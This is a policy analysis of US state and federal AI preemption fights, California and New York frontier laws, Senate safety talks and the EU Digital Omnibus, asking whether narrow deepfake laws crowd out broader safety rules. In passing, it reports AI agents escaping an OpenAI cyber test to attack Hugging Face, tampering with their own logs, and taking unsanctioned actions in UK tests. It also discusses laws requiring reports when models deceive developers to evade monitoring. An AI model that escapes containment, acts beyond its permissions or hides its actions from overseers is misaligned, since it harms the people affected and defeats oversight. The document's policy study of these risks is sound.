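Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models and systems. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a compromise cut the ten years to five, and the Senate then removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. No state had a frontier law in force at the time, but the moratorium would have blocked California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law later that year.

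The five-year version resembled the imaginary bill. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had negotiated exceptions for state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Frontier laws got no exception. Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians against voice cloning, then decided the exceptions were too weak and joined the effort to remove the moratorium.

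Her change of mind suggests that narrow state laws can protect broader ones, because an override that threatens both gives supporters of each a reason to oppose it. If the exceptions had satisfied her, the moratorium might have survived and blocked the frontier laws too. This is thin evidence, though, as some senators opposed the moratorium simply because they thought states should make their own laws.

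By November, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to override state AI laws, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the order instead created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. It also directed two presidential advisers to draft a bill preempting state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

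The order lists the subjects that this bill must leave to the states:

- "child safety protections";
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general reforms of permits;
- "State government procurement and use of AI";
- "other topics as shall be determined".

The list of exceptions includes neither frontier safety nor deepfakes of adults. SB 53 was already law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, so the proposed bill could have displaced both if its drafters judged them too burdensome. The exceptions also apply only to that bill, so the task force remained free to sue over a child-safety law.

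The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, the recommendations would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave the states some authority. A Senate Republican bill released the same day included an Energy Department programme to study frontier risks, including loss of control. The programme would add to the government's knowledge, but it would be a poor substitute for placing a duty on developers.

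### The House bills of 2026

The most serious proposals came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. A safety group immediately complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

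For three years, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. States could still have enforced general laws, as well as rules on how companies offer AI products and how people use them. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 the most. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law. The Forum's reading fits the draft's wording better, and the sponsors later named SB 315 as a target of their revised bill.

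That revision is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. It forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The incidents include "loss of control over a deployed model", so a state could no longer require a developer to report one. The bill then preserves the states' power to:

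- enforce general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- "regulate the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", including through criminal law, without placing duties on developers over training, testing or release;
- pass laws on "the protection of minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems";
- govern how state agencies buy and use AI.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the override targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Like the imaginary bill, it would end state duties to report loss of control while leaving state laws that criminalize deepfakes in place.

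The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would replace state duties with federal ones, some of them stronger. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks that cover decisions about internal use, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report critical incidents, including any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not the model is on the market. The largest developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Disobeying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

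According to Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Obernolte and Trahan's bill the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he wanted some flaws fixed. Obernolte and Trahan proposed replacing one set of broader mechanisms with another, which is very different from replacing them with a deepfake law.

The exchange still has gaps. The federal duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the override protects anyone who builds an AI model. Suppose that better methods let a company match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using only a quarter as many, or 5 × 10²⁵. If that were its largest model, the company would not have to tell the federal government if it lost control of the model, and no state could require a report. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

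Timing is another weakness. The override would take effect immediately, but developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. Unless Congress fixed this, companies could go a year with no legal duty to publish one. The June draft's override would have expired after three years, but the July version has no expiry date. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still reported the June draft's three-year limit in September.

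The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, and that the act's provision overriding state laws had made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

Two newer House plans appeared on 19 November. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced a separate plan in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Both plans would keep stronger state laws, making the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. But summaries and outlines are not binding, and the final wording will matter a lot because an override can depend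 on a single adjective.

| Proposal | What states could not enforce | What it would save | State frontier laws displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, struck out July 2025 | Most laws limiting AI, for ten years, later five | Laws that help AI; in the compromise, some child-safety and likeness laws | SB 53 and RAISE, before they took effect |
| Bill requested by the executive order, December 2025 | Laws in conflict with a "minimally burdensome" policy | Child safety, data centres, state procurement | Potentially SB 53 and RAISE |
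| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | General laws and rules on products and their use | Mainly SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, state procurement | The same three, in those areas |
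| House plans, November 2026 | Weaker rules, if the final texts set a floor | Stronger state laws | None that is stronger than the federal rule |

### One national standard and the reply to it

Supporters of overriding state laws point out that AI companies sell the same model in every state. The White House argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate business beyond their borders. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would set a uniform standard and prevent a patchwork of state laws.

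A federal agency can hire specialists whom Illinois might struggle to find, see reports from every developer at once, and act on classified information. A national law would also still apply to a developer that stopped doing business in California. If Congress will pass strong duties only if it also bars states from going further, an advocate who fears loss of control could reasonably accept the bargain.

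The argument about start-ups is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because few start-ups can afford to train models with 10²⁶ operations. The patchwork of state laws is also fairly small so far. The three laws resemble one another, and the June draft closely tracked them. A developer facing deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours can meet both by reporting within 72 hours.

Opponents mainly reply that Congress can set a national standard without blocking stricter state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She added that it traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws for nothing. That goes too far, since the draft spared most laws on the use of AI and created real duties. But the Future of Privacy Forum saw a risk to some of those laws, such as a chatbot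 law that required changes to a model's training.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for a strong federal floor and warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also signed the letter. It had opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases. Its position suggests that some critics would accept a ceiling on a few subjects even though they prefer a floor.

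The change between the June and July texts is the best argument for a floor. State laws require developers to report, under certain conditions, when a model deceives them to get around monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June draft left this out. Had Congress passed that draft, the state requirement could have disappeared for three years with no federal one to replace it. The sponsors added deception in July, after seven weeks of comments. Congress rarely corrects a statute that quickly, so under a ceiling a similar oversight could last for years.

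### Was Europe's ban traded for a delay?

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, combined a narrow rule, a ban on nudifying tools, with a postponement of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the starting date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

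The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The proposal contained no ban on nudifiers, and Spain asked for one only in early 2026, after the Grok scandal. Governments and the Commission therefore wanted the delay before there was a ban to offer in return, which counts against the apparent bargain in which companies accepted a popular ban and received a delay.

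In its written comments, Belgium was reluctant to let the ban hold up the package, which suggests that it saw the ban as a possible obstacle to delaying the high-risk duties. That concern makes sense, because those duties would have started to apply in August if the negotiators had missed their deadline.

There may still have been a looser kind of trade, in which members of the European Parliament who disliked the delay found the package easier to support because it included a ban they could defend to voters. Written comments would not necessarily show this. But the delay would probably have passed without the ban.

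The postponed duties mainly concern particular applications, and they require risk management, human oversight and accuracy whether or not anyone means harm. Postponing them somewhat weakens protection against loss of control, for example where an AI system helps to run a power grid. But they were never meant to govern how a frontier developer trains and tests its models.

The AI Act covers those models in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI, and the Omnibus kept that chapter's duties. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, within days of the Omnibus taking effect. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report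 serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so.

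The Omnibus is therefore a poor example of crowding out. The EU adopted a remedy aimed at misuse, and its main mechanism against loss of control became enforceable the same summer. The Act's exclusion for research and testing may exempt internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, but that exclusion dates from the original 2024 Act, so the nudification ban did not cause it.

### Drafting a law that displaces nothing

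Legislators who want only a deepfake law can write one that leaves broader state laws in force. The simplest safeguard is a savings clause that preserves stronger state duties on developers and state laws on children and deepfakes. Saying nothing about state law is riskier, because a company may persuade a court that Congress meant to override it.

A savings clause can fail to protect state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, even though the federal car-safety statute preserved lawsuits under state and local law. The Court did so because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. An AI bill should therefore state that a stricter state duty does not conflict with the federal one, and that a developer subject to both must meet the stricter one.

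Congress can also keep an override out of a popular bill and vote on it separately. The Senate did something like this in 2025, when an amendment forced a vote on the moratorium alone and almost nobody voted to keep it. Other AI rules can still share a bill, but a clause that takes power from the states deserves its own vote, since few voters will notice it in a bill that also bans fake nudes.

If legislators accept an override, they can limit the damage by setting when it starts and ends. A state duty could lapse only when the matching federal duty comes into force, which would close the FRONTIER Act's gap of a year or more. The override could also expire after three years, as in the June draft, unless Congress reviewed the federal rules and voted to renew it. The federal duties should not expire on the same day, because a deadlocked Congress would then leave developers without federal duties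 while the states were still rebuilding their own.

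## What happened to broader AI laws after narrow ones passed

California, New York and Congress have all passed narrow AI laws and then considered broader ones. The broader bills should have struggled if the narrow laws crowded them out, and done better if the narrow laws' success spilled over to them.

### California's seventeen signatures and one veto

In August 2024, California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom many AI bills. The broadest was SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It would also have had to report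 safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 included a know-your-customer rule for companies that rent out large computing clusters. Its other main duties would have applied whether or not anyone meant harm, and would have covered internal use because they began before training.

Newsom dealt with the narrow bills first. On 17 September he signed laws against deceptive election deepfakes. Two days later he signed a law on sexual deepfakes and California's first act on marking AI content. On 29 September he vetoed the broader bill, SB 1047.

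In his veto message, Newsom wrote that work by experts had led to "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks posed by AI", which he had signed in the previous 30 days. A press statement issued with the veto gave the number as 17 and mentioned deepfakes and watermarks. He was plainly using the narrow laws to show that he had not ignored AI.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought the broader bill could give the public a "false sense of security", a criticism that Edelman's followers might also make of a deepfake law.

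None of these objections depends on the laws Newsom had just signed. Leading AI companies and several of California's members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and would have done so even if nobody had written a deepfake bill. A veto message is meant to persuade, so it is weak evidence of why a governor acted. At most, the narrow laws made the veto easier to defend.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader AI bill, in the same session as the narrow bills. This counts against the idea that narrow laws crowd out broader ones, since the narrow bills evidently had not used up legislators' time or interest.

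### The law that came a year later

Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on a replacement, and Wiener tried again with SB 53. He introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the state senate approved the final version 29 to 8 that September, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

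SB 53 covers both misuse and loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In such an incident, a model could give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

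The law also covers developers' internal use of their models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk of models getting around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

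The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, the incident can be reportable without injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-known case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes, but under those conditions it may fall outside the incident rules of the best-known law on the subject. It injured nobody, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control. The agents' tampering with their own logs might count as deception, since the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could dispute at length whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

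Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with European law that found related gaps in SB 53. The law does not require near misses to be reported. It also has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, or to escalate an incident because the harm would be irreversible. Near misses are not rare. In ten test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

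SB 53 is also much milder than SB 1047. It requires no shutdown capability or yearly audit, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The year's delay and the weaker statute could be partly due to crowding out by the narrow laws of 2024. But Newsom's academic advisers had recommended an approach based on transparency, and the companies that fought SB 1047 still had the same reasons to fight a strong successor.

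California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, though neither law requires a kill switch. As LaCasse describes them in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813 sets a date of 1 January 2028 for a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models on the market. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers.

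Both laws are broader, but they may do little about companies' internal use of models if the assessments cover only models put on the market. They also come late, since SB 1047 would have brought in outside auditors from January 2026, at least two years before the date in SB 813.

In the same month, Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote the state's rules on marking AI content. California has passed narrow and broader laws together, and its broader laws have grown stronger since the veto. Narrow laws therefore don't necessarily stop a legislature from going further, though California might have done so sooner without them.

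### New York follows California

In 2023, New York outlawed sharing AI-made sexual images without consent. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers, and later that month she signed the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models.

The legislature had passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul agreed to sign after legislators accepted amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. The law creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

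California's example explains New York's RAISE Act better than New York's own deepfake law does. Hochul presented the act as building on California's framework, and the amendments borrowed heavily from it. New York did pass narrow laws before this broad one, which fits spillover from narrow laws to broad ones. But California's broad law seems to have made New York's easier to pass, and that kind of spillover doesn't show whether deepfake laws help.

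### Congress after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses intimate deepfakes, by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. More than 18 months after President Trump signed it, Congress has not passed a broad AI safety law. This would be expected if narrow laws crowd out broader ones, but Congress had never passed a broad law before the Act either, so it might not have passed one anyway.

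In the Senate's most serious attempt at a broader law, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a safety bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, in September 2026. Cruz and Klobuchar had also led the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate. Their involvement in both may be the kind of spillover that Kingdon described, or it may reflect their committee positions. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, and Klobuchar is a member, so they would probably have been involved in any AI bill.

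The talks followed two months of bad news about AI agents. According to LaCasse, people with knowledge of the talks said they were prompted mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. OpenAI was also urging members of Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

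Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Under one version, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

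A duty of care on developers is a broader mechanism, but the senators mostly described its purpose as preventing misuse. Cruz said he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help people develop biological or nuclear weapons. In Rozen's account, only Klobuchar described the aim more generally, as government oversight of the greatest risks.

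Fear of losing control of AI started the talks, but two of the senators involved publicly described a bill about weapons and hackers. They may have chosen this framing only because voters and colleagues understand a biological weapon more easily than a misaligned system. But it could also have affected the law. If the final text had defined catastrophic risk by how much a model helps an attacker, a model could have passed every test and still evaded its developer's control.

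A power to block releases also would not have applied to the unreleased prototype that carried out most of the July attack. OpenAI's agents escaped while it was testing whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, so a law that required more such tests would also need to require safe containment.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The negotiators had little time. The House planned to sit for only one week before the midterm elections on 3 November, and the Senate for three. By 16 September the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

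Less than two weeks later the talks had stalled. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He called this frustrating.

Nobody in these accounts blamed the delay on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Lack of time and disagreement over the text explain it well enough. Congress had finished with the deepfake law 16 months earlier, so it was no longer taking up time. If another AI topic was competing for attention in September, it was probably the cost of electricity. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on data centres' effect on household bills.

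*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kennedy planned a bill requiring a kill switch, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but that senators expected none of these proposals to advance. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In the House, Ted Lieu renewed his call for kill-switch provisions after Coxon's resignation. Lieu also sponsors the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, so working on a narrow bill had not ended his interest in a broad one.

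In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders that is mainly about loss of control. It criticizes AI companies for not being fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and it asks for mandatory government standards and independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The signatories include Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which are better known for their work on children and families. The letter says rules on children's chatbots also deserve attention, but it does not offer them as a substitute for these measures.

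This is some evidence for the second step of the coalition argument, that concern about nearer harms leads to support for broader rules. But signing a letter requires little of a group, and the July attack may have persuaded these groups without the earlier campaigns.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day news of the standstill appeared, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

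These commitments resemble a broader mechanism, but they are voluntary, so a company that breaks one does not break the law. It may still embarrass itself and annoy the White House, which can matter a great deal to a firm that wants government contracts. How much the accord does about loss of control will depend on the January standards and on whether the auditors can examine internal tests.

A voluntary accord could crowd out a safety law more easily than a law against deepfakes could, because the accord claims to deal with the same danger as the safety law. A senator could more credibly cite the accord than the TAKE IT DOWN Act as an answer to escaped agents. The talks had already stalled before the accord was signed, so the signing did not cause the standstill. But senators may have known that something like it was coming, because LaCasse recounts that the White House had shared an outline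 of a voluntary security framework with several companies in August. The signatories of the September letter saw the risk of crowding out, and argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

The accord has not ended the demand for legislation. After winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats prepared bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, strengthen consumer protection and perhaps clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. These were plans for after January, and the report named no specific bill. Any bill Congress passed would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

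| Measure | Main requirements | Loss of control | Internal use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audit | Covered | Covered | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety framework, incident reports | Covered, but most incidents count only after an injury | Covered by the framework and regular summaries | In force since January 2026 |
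| RAISE Act, New York | Close to SB 53, with faster reports | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 813, California | Independent organisations to assess new frontier models | Depends on what they assess | Doubtful | Signed; date of January 2028 |
| AB 1405, California | Register of AI auditors | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Signed; register due by January 2029 |
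| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune proposal | Duty of care, power to block releases | Depends on the definition of catastrophic risk | Unclear | Not enacted; talks stalled in September |
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | Signed, but voluntary |
| Democrats' planned bills | Independent testing, consumer protection, perhaps liability | Unclear | Unclear | Planned for after January |

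### Twenty governments outside the United States and China

A wider comparison might show whether places with narrow AI laws also tend to have broader ones. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that have some influence on AI policy but no company building frontier models. The 20 include the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya.

The researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that each government had published by 30 July 2026. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, or if it contained rules on risks specific to such AI. Documents that covered loss of control or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons qualified automatically. The researchers then divided each of the 101 qualifying documents into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded which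 of four topics each provision covered: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, or incident reporting. An AI model helped to code about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text.

The survey includes 382 provisions, only 22% of them in binding law. Of its 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

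Loss of control is covered slightly better. It appears in 11 of the more than 60 provisions on risk assessment, the same number as help with weapons. Five of those 11, all from the EU, require an assessment before release. Several documents also contain prohibitions related to loss of control, but nearly three-quarters of these prohibitions are in documents from the United Arab Emirates, where almost all the rules are advisory.

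Schwab and colleagues have no separate category for synthetic media in their list of risks, so they might count a deepfake rule under children's safety or the manipulation of society. Their survey would also miss some of these rules, because it includes an older law against intimate images only if the text expressly covers AI-made material. The closest comparison is between broad groups. All but one of the prohibitions in the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

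The survey confirms that governments prohibit harmful uses much more often than dangerous capabilities. It also suggests a reason other than crowding out. Prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online-safety law already covered the underlying conduct, so legislators could add AI to an existing statute. No older body of law covers software that evades its developer. Governments without a frontier developer also have less power over how companies build models, so they have less reason to regulate it.

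Results vary by jurisdiction. The EU has many prohibitions on uses and also the strongest duties on developers. Britain has 12 binding provisions in two statutes on online safety and crime, none of which places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Peru has only prohibitions. South Korea passed a broad AI law that requires risk assessments but doesn't mention loss of control.

A broad Brazilian AI bill from 2023 was still in committee in July 2026. In the meantime, judicial and electoral authorities had adopted binding rules on AI in the courts and on synthetic election material. Brazil looks most like a case of narrow rules crowding out a broader law, but making these rules did not take up the legislature's time.

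Chile's broad bill has also stalled, and two Chilean experts in the survey expected it to go no further in its present form. One said that universities, businesses and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings, and both said that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. In Canada, an expert said there was no general AI law because the government wanted to commercialise the technology. None of these explanations involves a narrow law that had satisfied the demand for action, though interviews with so few people could easily have missed such a case.

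### Why the record cannot settle the argument

The tendency of keen legislatures to pass both kinds of law can make narrow laws look helpful even where they do harm. Suppose that a country has 10 keen states and 40 reluctant ones, and that in every state a deepfake law makes a broader law less likely:

| | With a deepfake law | Chance of a broader law | Without a deepfake law | Chance of a broader law |
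|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen states | 9 | 30% | 1 | 40% |
| Reluctant states | 20 | 1% | 20 | 2% |
| All states | 29 | 10% | 21 | 4% |

Having a deepfake law reduced the chance of a broader law everywhere. In the bottom row, states with deepfake laws were still more than twice as likely to pass a broader law, because nearly all the keen states had a deepfake law. A researcher who looked only at that row might wrongly conclude that deepfake laws cause spillover.

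State counts provide almost no evidence about whether passing a deepfake law affects a state's chance of passing a frontier AI law, because so few states lack a deepfake law. All but a few American states had one by mid-2025, and only California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws. Suppose that 47 states had a deepfake law and three did not. Even if deepfake laws made no difference, each of those three states would have had only about a 6% chance of passing a frontier law, and there would be a more than 80% chance that none of them did.

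Researchers sometimes get around this problem by comparing places where a bill barely passed with places where it barely failed, since those places are probably alike in other ways. This comparison is seldom possible for deepfake bills, because when a bill passes by 409 votes to 2, there is no similar legislature where it narrowly failed.

It is also hard to tell from dates alone whether narrow AI laws crowd out broader ones or help them pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 within two weeks of signing the deepfake laws, which looked like crowding out in October 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later, so by October 2025 the same record looked like spillover. Congress's record might change just as much by the end of 2027.

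The events of 2026 also do not show how Congress would respond to serious misuse of AI, such as a terrorist using it to make a biological weapon or a criminal gang using it to shut down hospitals. The year's biggest shock was a loss-of-control event, though a small one, and it led to proposals for broader rules.

The Grok scandal is the closest thing to a misuse shock in the same year, and lawmakers responded narrowly to the particular harm it caused. Within weeks, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act and Spain proposed the EU's ban on nudifying tools. Two shocks are too few to establish a rule, and a biological attack would frighten people far more than fake nudes did. But Cruz and Cantwell described even a bill prompted by runaway agents mainly as protection against weapons and hackers. After an actual attack, legislators would have much more reason to write a law about attackers and leave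 out models that act on their own.
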